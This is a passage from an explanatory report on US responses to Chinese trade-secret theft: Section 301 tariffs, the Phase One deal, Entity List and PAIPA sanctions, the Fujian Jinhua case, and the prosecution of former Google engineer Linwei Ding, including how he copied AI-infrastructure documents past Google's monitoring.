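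3. USTR decides whether the practices justify a penalty. Breaking a trade agreement qualifies, but so does conduct that is "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, even if it breaks no international rule.
4. USTR proposes a penalty, takes comments on it and imposes it, following any instructions from the president. The penalty lapses after four years unless an American company that benefits from it asks USTR to continue it.

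USTR investigates and decides Section 301 cases, and it doesn't have to name a culprit or convince a jury. Tariffs are its usual penalty, but the law also allows fees or restrictions on foreign services. This would matter in an AI case because a Chinese company selling online access to a stolen model would be selling a service, which does not pass through customs.

USTR opened the China investigation in August 2017 on Trump's instructions. It held a hearing on 10 October and received about 70 submissions from companies, trade associations, academics and others, according to USTR's *Section 301 Fact Sheet*. The first tariffs took effect on 6 July 2018, less than eleven months after the investigation began, whereas the PLA indictment came four years after some of the thefts it described.

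### The findings of March 2018

USTR published its report on 22 March 2018. It concluded that the Chinese government's practices were unreasonable or discriminatory and cost the American economy at least $50 billion a year, as King & Spalding's *Section 301 Investigation Update* summarised. The report made four findings:

- **Forced transfer.** China used joint-venture requirements, limits on foreign ownership and its licensing procedures to pressure American companies into handing over technology.
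- **Unequal licensing rules.** Chinese regulations stopped American companies from licensing technology on market terms. For example, a Chinese licensee owned any improvements it made to the technology, whatever the contract provided.
- **Directed acquisitions.** The government guided and financed Chinese purchases of American companies to obtain technologies named in its industrial plans.
- **Hacking.** The government carried out and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to take trade secrets and other confidential business information.

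Only the fourth finding describes theft in the ordinary sense. The other three concern deals that American companies signed, sometimes under heavy pressure.

USTR wrote that the Chinese government had been hacking into American commercial networks for more than a decade and had taken negotiating positions and internal correspondence as well as technical data. Much of its evidence was already public, including the PLA indictment and Mandiant's work on Unit 61398. USTR added a request that the oil company CNOOC had made to Chinese military intelligence. It also judged that intrusions matching China's industrial goals had continued after the 2015 pledge. USTR made this accusation publicly eight months before Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was violating the agreement.

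The $50 billion harm estimate is much harder to assess. The administration said a team of economists and specialists from several agencies produced it, but did not publish their calculation or divide the total among the four findings, so nobody outside the government can tell how much of it was attributed to hacking. USTR then chose about $50 billion worth of imports to tax and presented that as proportionate to the harm, but a 25% tariff on those goods raises at most $12.5 billion a year. Other estimates of such losses are no more reliable. In 2017 a private commission on intellectual property theft put the annual cost to the United States at between $225 billion and $600 billion, a range that included counterfeit goods and pirated software and was not limited to China.

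Trump combined tariffs with a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018) describes a memorandum in which he told USTR to consider tariffs and to bring the case. The case concerned China's licensing rules, the practice most clearly covered by WTO law. China rewrote those rules in March 2019, and the United States suspended the case.

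### The tariff lists and China's retaliation

USTR published the tariffs in numbered lists of products. The values below are annual American imports from China before the tariffs.

| List | Took effect | Imports covered | US rate | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 July 2018 | $34 billion | 25% | 25% on $34 billion of US goods the same day |
| 2 | 23 August 2018 | $16 billion | 25% | 25% on $16 billion the same day |
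| 3 | 24 September 2018 | $200 billion | 10%, then 25% from May 2019 | 5% or 10% on $60 billion the same day, then up to 25% from June 2019 |
| 4A | 1 September 2019 | About $120 billion | 15%, then 7.5% from February 2020 | 5% or 10% on further goods, halved in February 2020 |
| 4B | Planned for 15 December 2019 | About $160 billion | 15%, never imposed | Matching increases, also suspended |

China's first three rounds of retaliatory tariffs covered $110 billion of the roughly $130 billion in American goods it had bought in 2017, which left it little more to tax. It targeted politically important products, above all soybeans. American soybean exports to China fell from about $12 billion in 2017 to $3 billion in 2018, and the Trump administration announced up to $28 billion in aid for farmers.

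Only Lists 1 and 2 responded directly to the March 2018 findings. USTR justified the later lists as changes to the original action, needed because China had retaliated and not reformed. In November 2018 it published an update concluding that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China’s Policies and Practices*. By the end of 2019, more than four-fifths of the taxed goods were on the later lists.

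The United States argued at the WTO that the tariffs protected public morals because theft and coercion offend American standards of right and wrong. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled against the United States on Lists 1 and 3. The panel accepted that such standards could count as public morals, but found that the United States had not explained how taxing the products it chose would protect them. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body had too few members to hear cases, so the ruling never took effect.

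### The Phase One deal

The two governments signed a partial settlement, known as Phase One, on 15 January 2020. The United States halved the List 4A rate and dropped List 4B, but kept the other tariffs. In return, China made several promises about trade secrets:

- It would treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade secret theft and hold any person or company liable, not only business competitors.
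- In civil cases, once the owner of a secret had produced reasonable evidence of theft, the accused would have to show that it had not stolen the secret.
- Owners would no longer have to prove actual losses before police could open a criminal investigation.
- Officials would face penalties for disclosing secrets that companies had submitted to regulators.

China had already written the first two into its competition law in April 2019, during the talks. All of them rely on Chinese police and courts, which are unlikely to investigate the MSS. China also promised not to force technology transfers or to direct acquisitions of foreign technology under industrial plans that distort markets. Phase One therefore dealt with three of the four findings, but it did not include a promise by the Chinese government to stop its own hacking of American companies. Negotiators left that issue for a second phase,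 which the two governments never concluded.

Unlike the 2015 pledge, the deal had an enforcement clause. A government with a complaint would raise it first with designated officials, then with deputy-level officials, and finally with USTR and a Chinese vice premier. If they could not agree, the complaining side could impose a proportionate penalty, such as a tariff, without going to an outside arbitrator. The other side could not retaliate if the penalty was imposed in good faith. If it was imposed in bad faith, the other side's only remedy was to leave the agreement on 60 days' notice. The clause made penalties quick to impose, but the complaining government had to risk the whole deal over each dispute.

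China's most measurable promise was to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels, or about $502 billion in all. In *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (2022), Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, found that China bought about 58% of that total, less than if it had stayed at its 2017 level. The pandemic stopped most travel and Boeing's best-selling airliner was grounded for much of the period, but China also fell short in energy, buying little more than a third of what it had promised.

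The United States never imposed a penalty under the clause for this shortfall. USTR opened a new Section 301 investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended.

### Who paid

American businesses and consumers bore almost all of the cost of the 2018 tariffs, although Trump often said that China was paying them. American importers pay tariffs to US customs, but Chinese exporters could have absorbed the cost by lowering their prices. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein tested whether they did in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019). Using monthly customs records for thousands of narrowly defined products from every supplying country, they compared price changes for products that faced new tariffs with price changes for those that did not. The pre-duty prices of the taxed goods barely moved relative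 to the others, which showed that exporters had absorbed very little of the cost.

By December 2018, the tariffs introduced that year were costing Americans $3.2 billion a month in tax and another $1.4 billion a month in lost efficiency, for instance when companies switched to more expensive suppliers to avoid the duty. Those totals include tariffs on steel, aluminium, washing machines and solar panels from countries other than China.

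*Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo et al., 2021) reached a similar result for Chinese goods, using confidential price data from the US government. It also found that shop prices rose much less than import prices, which suggests that American retailers absorbed part of the cost. American exporters, by contrast, did lower their prices on goods that China taxed. The pattern seems to have continued with the 2025 tariffs. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 90% of their cost fell on Americans, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026).

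The tariffs still hurt China, because it lost sales. The US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that they had reduced imports of the affected Chinese goods by an average of 13%. *Illuminating the Effects of the US-China Tariff War on China's Economy* (2021), by Davin Chor and Bingjing Li, used satellite images of night-time lights as a measure of local economic activity. It estimated that income per person fell by about 2.5% in the hardest-hit areas, home to 2.5% of China's population, compared with areas that the tariffs did not affect. Up to 70% of the population lived in areas with almost no direct exposure to the tariffs. The heaviest losses therefore fell on towns that made goods for export, whether or not anyone there had used stolen technology.

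### What the 2024 review found

Joe Biden's administration inherited the tariffs and reviewed them when they reached the four-year limit. USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024) ran from May 2022 to May 2024. It found that the tariffs had been effective but that China had not yet eliminated the practices that prompted them, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. to Continue Section 301 Tariffs* (2024). "Effective" meant only that China had taken some steps and that American companies were less exposed. The review also found that China was still using aggressive hacking and theft to acquire technology, according to Braumiller Law Group's *Hot Topics in International Trade* (2024).

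USTR kept all the existing tariffs and proposed increases on $18 billion of imports, according to King & Spalding's *USTR Releases the Results Of Its Four-Year Review* (2024). The rate on electric cars would rise from 25% to 100%, and the rate on some battery parts from 7.5% to 25%. The rate on face masks, previously between 0% and 7.5%, would also rise to 25%. USTR (2024) largely adopted these proposals that September.

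The products chosen show how far the tariffs had moved from their original purpose. The United States imported very few Chinese electric cars, so the 100% rate mainly protected American carmakers from future competition. It raised tariffs on masks because of shortages during the pandemic. Neither increase was likely to penalize the MSS or its hackers.

### Why Washington came to rely on Section 301

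In 2025 Trump imposed much broader tariffs under a national emergencies law that required no investigation. The Supreme Court struck them down 6–3 on 20 February 2026 (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*), and the government had to refund importers. Trump then imposed a 10% tariff on imports worldwide under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days. In May the Court of International Trade ruled that this tariff also exceeded his powers.

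Section 301 had already survived a similar challenge in September 2025, when a federal appeals court upheld Lists 3 and 4A. Importers had argued that USTR exceeded its authority by expanding the original action to those lists. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, calls Section 301 one of the "more durable" options and says the administration aims to replace lost revenue.

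The first replacement tariffs arrived on 23 July, hours before the 10% tariff expired. They covered 60 trading partners and concerned forced labour, which experts quoted by the South China Morning Post regarded as a pretext. *Liberation Day 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reported that China's rate was 12.5%. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies were maintaining excess factory capacity, and it proposed further tariffs. The ceiling for most Chinese goods is 20%, including the forced-labour duty, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The new duty would therefore add at most 7.5 percentage points. Bloomberg had reported the same increase in August, as quoted in Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026).

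| Section 301 tariff on China | Rate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer, Lists 1 to 3 | 25% on most goods | In force |
| Technology transfer, List 4A | 7.5% on most goods | In force |
| 2024 increases on selected goods | 25% to 100% | In force |
| Forced labour | 12.5% | In force since July 2026 |
| Excess capacity | Up to 20%, including the forced-labour duty | Proposed; hearings open on 25 January 2027 |

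The newer duties come on top of the technology tariffs, so importers would pay about 45% on products from Lists 1 to 3 if USTR adopted its proposal. VOA's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) likewise puts the total for some goods above 40%.

Neither of the 2026 cases is about technology theft. They also target allies that Washington needs to join it in blaming China for hacking. The European Union and Japan, which both made statements about hacking in July 2021, face proposed excess-capacity rates of up to 15%. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the tariffs will hurt efforts to deal with excess capacity itself.

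### The trade truce

The tariffs now operate within a truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China agreed to suspend most of its retaliation. Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) lists what Beijing extended on 9 November 2026, now until 10 January 2027:

- It will keep a 24% tariff on American goods suspended, while still charging 10%.
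- It will continue to waive export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies.
- It will not apply its measures against 11 American firms on one blacklist and 16 on another.
- It will keep special port fees on American-linked ships suspended.

In return, Washington accepted a limit on its own tariffs. *US so-called ‘overcapacity’ tariffs can’t fix productivity woes* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry says the United States "explicitly committed" to keeping replacement tariffs at or below 20%. The November proposal had the same ceiling. The limit does not apply to the older technology tariffs.

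The governments have also each proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. AP's *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026) gives American hair products and Chinese toys as examples. The cuts were not yet final in November. Nothing on Reuters' list concerns hacking or trade secrets, and Washington has already shelved planned sanctions on the MSS because of the truce.

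The truce is also fragile. USTR's hearings on excess capacity open 15 days after it is due to expire, and China has said it will adjust its own tariffs in response to US actions. Almazora cites a CNBC report that China's rate could rise to 40% if Beijing breaks the agreement.

### How well tariffs answer theft

A tariff is based on a product's country of origin, regardless of what its maker has done. It therefore falls on a Chinese toymaker that has never stolen anything but not on a company that builds aircraft parts from stolen designs for Chinese customers. USTR tried to target the tariffs more closely by filling List 1 with goods from industries that Beijing was promoting, such as aerospace and robotics. But a company in those industries would have paid the same rate even after it stopped using stolen technology.

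The tariffs also punish so many things at once that Beijing cannot tell what it would gain by ending the theft. The 2018 case covered joint ventures and licensing as well as hacking, and the talks that followed added farm exports and the trade deficit. When USTR found in 2024 that hacking had continued, it raised tariffs on electric cars and masks. If China had stopped hacking companies altogether in 2019, it would still have faced most of these complaints.

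A president can lower tariffs in exchange for something else. This is partly a strength, since a penalty that can never be lifted gives its target no reason to change. But in 2020 Trump gave up part of the tariffs mainly for export sales and legal changes, without getting a promise on government hacking. Since 2025 he has also had reason to be careful about new penalties, because China can respond by restricting critical minerals that American manufacturers need.

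Defenders of the tariffs reply that Beijing ignores smaller measures. Robert Lighthizer, US Trade Representative from 2017 to 2021, argues in *No Trade Is Free* (2023) that decades of dialogue had produced only promises that China did not keep. Jamieson Greer, the current US Trade Representative, made the same argument about excess capacity in November 2026, saying that years of declarations at the G7, the G20 and the WTO had not brought meaningful change. The indictments give their argument some support, since charging a few officers did China almost no harm.

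The timing also gives defenders of the tariffs some support. China rewrote its licensing rules, strengthened its trade secret law and banned officials from forcing technology transfers, all in the spring of 2019, while it was negotiating under the tariffs. It had resisted some of these changes for years, but they were changes to published laws, which it could enforce as loosely as it liked. The evidence on covert theft counts against the tariffs. The Exchange attack came after Phase One, USTR itself found in 2024 that the hacking had continued, and the tariffs may have helped to erode the 2015 pledge. Defenders can answer that Washington never offered to lift tariffs in exchange for an end to the hacking, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have accepted.

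## Blacklisting the companies that benefit

A blacklist lets the US government penalise a firm it believes has profited from theft without also penalising that firm's competitors, as a tariff on a whole country's exports would. The Commerce Department can cut off a company's American supplies by putting it on the Entity List, and the Treasury can freeze its American assets through blocking sanctions. Since 2023 the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) has also authorised both measures, among other sanctions. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, is the clearest example of the damage a listing can do. Being put on the Entity List in 2018 halted its plans for mass production, more than five years before an American judge acquitted it of theft.

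### What each blacklist requires

| | Entity List | Blocking sanctions under the 2015 hacking order | PAIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce | The Treasury, after consulting State and Justice | The State Department, with input from other agencies |
| Trigger | Activity against US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Serious hacking, or knowingly using trade secrets that someone stole by hacking | Significant theft of American trade secrets by any method, or support for it |
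| Evidence | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Officials' own finding; no criminal standard of proof | The Act sets no standard |
| Main effect | Suppliers need a licence, which officials usually refuse | American assets frozen; Americans may not do business with the target | At least five of twelve sanctions, which can include the other two |

None of these requires a conviction. The Entity List doesn't require a theft either, and Commerce often uses it for military reasons. In 2025, CyberScoop reported that the department was listing nearly 20 Chinese and Taiwanese organisations to limit their access to American cloud, AI and quantum computing technology. A listed company can still sell to Americans and keep money in American banks, which a company under blocking sanctions can't do.

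The Chinese targets the Treasury has sanctioned under the 2015 order have mainly been hackers and their employers, including a Sichuan company it linked to breaches of American telecom networks. In March 2025 it sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that it said had employed numerous hackers backed by China. The company's majority owner, Zhou Shuai, was one of the two accused Silk Typhoon hackers. The order covers trade secrets only if they were stolen by hacking, so it does not apply to a manufacturer that builds from files an engineer carried out of the office.

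### Fujian Jinhua and Micron's memory chips

Fujian Jinhua was founded in 2016 to make DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. *SinoTech* (Brown and Lim, 2018) describes it as partly supported by the Fujian provincial government. Three companies made nearly all the world's DRAM, and Micron was the only American one. Jinhua had no DRAM technology of its own, so it paid United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop some.

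American prosecutors later alleged that UMC took much of its DRAM technology from Micron. Chen Zhengkun, who had run a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, joined UMC in 2015 and hired two former colleagues, who allegedly brought Micron's files with them. One had downloaded more than 900 files. Chen then took charge of Jinhua's DRAM factory. Prosecutors valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion and charged UMC, Jinhua and all three men with conspiring to commit economic espionage, among other crimes.

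Micron had already sued the two companies in California in December 2017. They responded with a patent case in Fujian, and in July 2018 a court there stopped Micron from selling some products in China. WorldECR (2018) noted this ban when it reported the American response to Jinhua that autumn.

The Commerce Department announced the listing on 29 October 2018, three days before prosecutors published their charges. In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018), the department justified it on economic and military grounds. It said Jinhua was close to finishing a large factory whose output, given the "likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the long-term survival of American DRAM suppliers. Officials feared that cheap Chinese chips would drive American makers out of business and deprive the armed forces of a supplier, according to Lawder's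 *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (2018). The department could therefore act on its judgment that Jinhua's production posed a risk, without having to establish who had stolen what.

From 30 October, suppliers needed a licence to send Jinhua anything covered by American export rules, and officials would deny applications by default, according to International Trade Compliance Update. The factory depended on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. These machines need spare parts, software and regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers, so the restrictions also affected equipment Jinhua had already installed. American suppliers withdrew their staff within days, and UMC suspended its development work. Jinhua could not begin mass production as planned.

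Bloomberg's *The Trump Administration Has Blocked Exports to Another Big Chinese Tech Firm* (2018) compared Jinhua's listing with an earlier ban that had nearly halted operations at ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. ZTE, which had broken American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, regained its supplies within months by paying a large fine, but Jinhua reached no such settlement.

The court cases took much longer. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, accepted a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges against UMC. Micron settled its dispute with Jinhua in December 2023. On 27 February 2024, after a non-jury trial, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case.

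Commerce may still have been right about the technology despite the verdict. UMC had admitted to theft and was developing Jinhua's chips, so Micron's designs could have reached the factory even though prosecutors could not prove Jinhua's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But by the time of the verdict, Jinhua had suffered a heavier penalty than UMC. An acquitted company also stays on the Entity List until it applies to the committee that listed it and the members unanimously agree to remove it.

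If the US had waited for the verdict, Jinhua could have spent those five years selling chips. The listing protected Micron from Jinhua, but not from Chinese competition in general. Another Chinese company, CXMT, began making DRAM in 2019 and became the country's largest producer.

### What PAIPA covers

PAIPA deals with trade secret theft directly, whatever method the thief used. Joe Biden signed it on 5 January 2023. The Act doesn't single out any country, but Burney, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *New Sanctions Authority for Theft of U.S. Trade Secrets by Foreign Persons*, quote a statement by its Senate sponsor, Chris Van Hollen, that makes clear China was a main target. Under the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), four groups of foreigners qualify for sanctions:

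- people and companies that have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets;
- those that have given such theft significant financial, material or technological support;
- entities that either group owns or controls, or that act on its behalf;
- chief executives and board members of foreign entities in the first two groups.

The theft must have taken place on or after the day Biden signed the Act. It must also have contributed to a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. A company acts "knowingly" if it knew or should have known about the theft, so it is risky to hire a competitor's engineer without asking whether they have brought stolen files.

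The Act does not define "significant theft" or set a minimum value or number of files, so officials can decide case by case. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* makes a similar point about "significant threat", and predicts that the government will use its discretion most aggressively in fields such as AI and semiconductors. The weights of a frontier model would probably qualify under any sensible reading, if their owner had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

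At least once a year, the president must send Congress an unclassified report naming every company and individual that qualifies. The president must then impose at least five of the Act's twelve sanctions on each company named, or waive them and explain to Congress why the waiver serves the national interest. The twelve include an asset freeze, addition to the Entity List, and bans on loans, investment and government contracts. Individuals automatically face an asset freeze and a visa ban.

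The Act cannot stop imports of goods, even those made with the stolen secret. To block those goods, a victim can ask the US International Trade Commission for an exclusion order under a separate law. The resulting investigation usually takes 16 to 18 months, according to Foley & Lardner.

### Three years without a sanction

The first report was due on 4 July 2023. That deadline and the next one passed before Biden assigned the job to anyone. In July 2024 he assigned it to the secretary of state in the White House's *Delegation of Functions and Authorities Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act* (2024) and directed intelligence, justice and commerce officials to supply information at least 90 days before each deadline.

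That still left several legal problems, which Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024) set out that October. Nobody knew how much proof the State Department would require, or whether it would wait for a court to find that a theft had occurred. A sanctioned company could challenge the decision in court, where judges no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The annual report also appeared to cover only the previous year's thefts, although investigations often take more than a year.

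These problems explain only part of the delay, because the Treasury regularly imposes sanctions under broadly worded orders without a criminal conviction. Diplomacy may have been another reason, as officials had held back sanctions over APT10 in 2018 to protect trade talks. PAIPA makes it harder to do this quietly, because once officials name a Chinese company in the report, they must either punish it or tell Congress why not. They can avoid that choice by not producing a report.

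The State Department first used the Act on 24 February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian company in St Petersburg that brokers "zero-day exploits". These are techniques for breaking into computers through software flaws that have no fix yet. Peter Williams, an Australian manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight of them from his employer between 2022 and 2025. The contractor meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies, but Williams sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The Treasury said Operation Zero resold them to "at least one unauthorized user", as reported in Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026).

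The State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates under PAIPA. On the same day, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The PAIPA sanctions added little in practice because the Treasury also sanctioned all three under the 2015 hacking order, which was enough to freeze their assets.

King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) takes the choice of a Russian target as a sign that the administration doesn't see PAIPA as solely an anti-China law. The Russian case was also an easy place to start, because Williams had already pleaded guilty and the US had no trade truce with Russia to protect.

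### Zhisuan and its investors

The first Chinese targets followed on 19 October 2026. They were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets. Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023 and promoted its ability to reproduce Google's AI infrastructure in China.

The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan for taking part in the theft or benefiting from it. It sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, for giving Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake. The other three targets were two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of those funds owns, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The department sanctioned these three only for their ties to MiraclePlus.

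EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that these findings do not establish that MiraclePlus took any of Google's material. The Act does not require such proof, and its clause on supporters also omits the word "knowingly", so an investor may qualify without knowing that the founder had stolen trade secrets. Venture capital firms that back former employees of American AI companies therefore have a reason to ask where the technology came from.

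OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, sets out five restrictions:

- a freeze on property within American jurisdiction and a ban on all transactions except importing goods;
- a ban on loans of more than $10 million a year from American financial institutions;
- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under American jurisdiction;
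- a ban on bank transfers and payments under American jurisdiction;
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of shares or debt.

The investment ban that China Money Network reported is only one of the five restrictions, and these are blocking sanctions after all. The freeze makes most of the other restrictions redundant, since Americans who may not deal with a company at all already cannot lend to it.

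The State Department chose the same five sanctions for Operation Zero, but the Russian broker received harsher treatment overall. The February notice, OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), placed the broker on the Treasury's main blocking list and warned foreigners that dealing with it could get them sanctioned too. The Chinese entities went on a separate list for menu-based sanctions, and the entries for MiraclePlus's two funds carry no such warning. The State Department also did not select the Entity List, so the PAIPA sanctions did not impose the export licensing rules that had crippled Jinhua.

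A licence gives Americans until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, its three affiliates and any companies those four majority-own. The licence does not cover Zhisuan, so most dealings with it had to stop at once.

The case also suggests an answer to Morgan Lewis's question about whether PAIPA covers only the previous year's thefts. Prosecutors had charged Ding in early 2024, so the thefts were more than two years old when the State Department acted. It evidently thought the law covered them, unless it counted Zhisuan as still benefiting. Unlike Commerce in the Jinhua case, the department waited for a jury to convict someone of the theft. The judge had thrown out Ding's economic espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government, but PAIPA doesn't require government involvement.

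China's Commerce Ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Three weeks later Beijing extended the trade truce anyway. Sanctions on a start-up and its backers were apparently too small to endanger the truce, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would react if Washington blacklisted a leading AI company.

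### Which companies a blacklist can hurt

Jinhua was unusually vulnerable because it had spent billions of dollars on a factory that could not run without American machines and had no established business to fall back on. Larger companies have more time to adapt. Huawei, which the US put on the Entity List in 2019 over alleged dealings with Iran, lost its access to the best foreign chips and much of its smartphone business. But by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Cutting off supplies had given Huawei and its Chinese suppliers a strong reason to develop replacements.

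MiraclePlus probably depends less on the United States than Jinhua did. The Treasury's notice also lists the two funds as Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, which suggests that they raise and invest Chinese currency and may hold few American assets. The firm could still lose business, because founders who hope to raise American money later may not want a sanctioned shareholder. A hacking contractor whose only customers are Chinese government agencies would lose even less from sanctions.

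A company that stole model weights would need advanced chips to run them, and a blacklist could limit how many more it could buy. But American suppliers already need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China, so a listing would take less from such a company than it took from Jinhua. The company could also keep running the model on chips it already owned without further help from the developer, whereas Jinhua needed visits from American engineers to finish its factory.

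## Prosecuting an insider: Linwei Ding and Google's AI chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, founded the Shanghai start-up that the State Department sanctioned in October 2026. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential documents about the computers that train Google's AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Seven months later the judge threw out the espionage convictions and then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The case is probably the nearest precedent in American courts for an insider's theft of a frontier model, although Ding did not take a model.

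### What Ding took

Google trains its models in data centres that join thousands of specialised chips into one supercomputer. Some of these chips are Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs itself, and others are graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys. Ding developed software that made the GPUs work efficiently, so Google let him read technical documents about the whole system. In the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, which cover four subjects:

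- the internal design of TPUs, and the machines and systems Google builds from them;
- the machines Google builds around GPUs;
- the software that lets the chips communicate and divides work among them;
- a custom network card, the SmartNIC, that moves data quickly between computers.

None of the categories includes model weights. A competitor with these documents would have known more about building a machine for training AI, but would still have needed to obtain the chips, build the machine and train a model. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence's technical expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they were worth little to competitors. The two opinions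 are partly compatible, since a document can save years of work without being enough to build from.

Prosecutors said Ding transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages. More than 2,000 of those pages contained Google's AI trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trial concerned 105 of the documents.

### How the files left Google unnoticed

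Google had software that monitored certain transfers of data out of its network. Ding avoided it in three steps:

1. He copied text and diagrams from Google's documents into Apple Notes, an ordinary note-taking app, on his company laptop.
2. He converted the notes into PDF files.
3. He uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account.

A Google security manager testified that the copying and pasting removed the information identifying Google as the author, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and the last of this series on 2 May 2023. Google's logs recorded the uploads, but nobody at the company appears to have looked for them until the end of 2023.

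Ding attracted attention only when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, during a trip to China. Google questioned him six days later. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and within weeks he downloaded those files to his own computer. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024.

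Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Google cut off his access, searched his network history and found his year of uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

The weights of a large model are too big to paste into a notes app, and a transfer of terabytes should be easier to notice than a few PDFs. But logs of employee activity protect a company only if someone examines them in time, and Google already had the evidence it needed in its logs.

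### The companies in China

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, e-mailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money without telling Google.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Zhisuan, to develop software that manages large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. In November 2023 he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An FBI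 agent testified that Ding had used a fake e-mail account to impersonate a Google vice president whom he had listed as a reference.

### From indictment to conviction

In March 2024 a grand jury charged Ding only with trade secret theft. In February 2025 a new indictment added economic espionage, charging him with seven counts of each crime, one for each category of secrets. The espionage counts carried longer maximum sentences but required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

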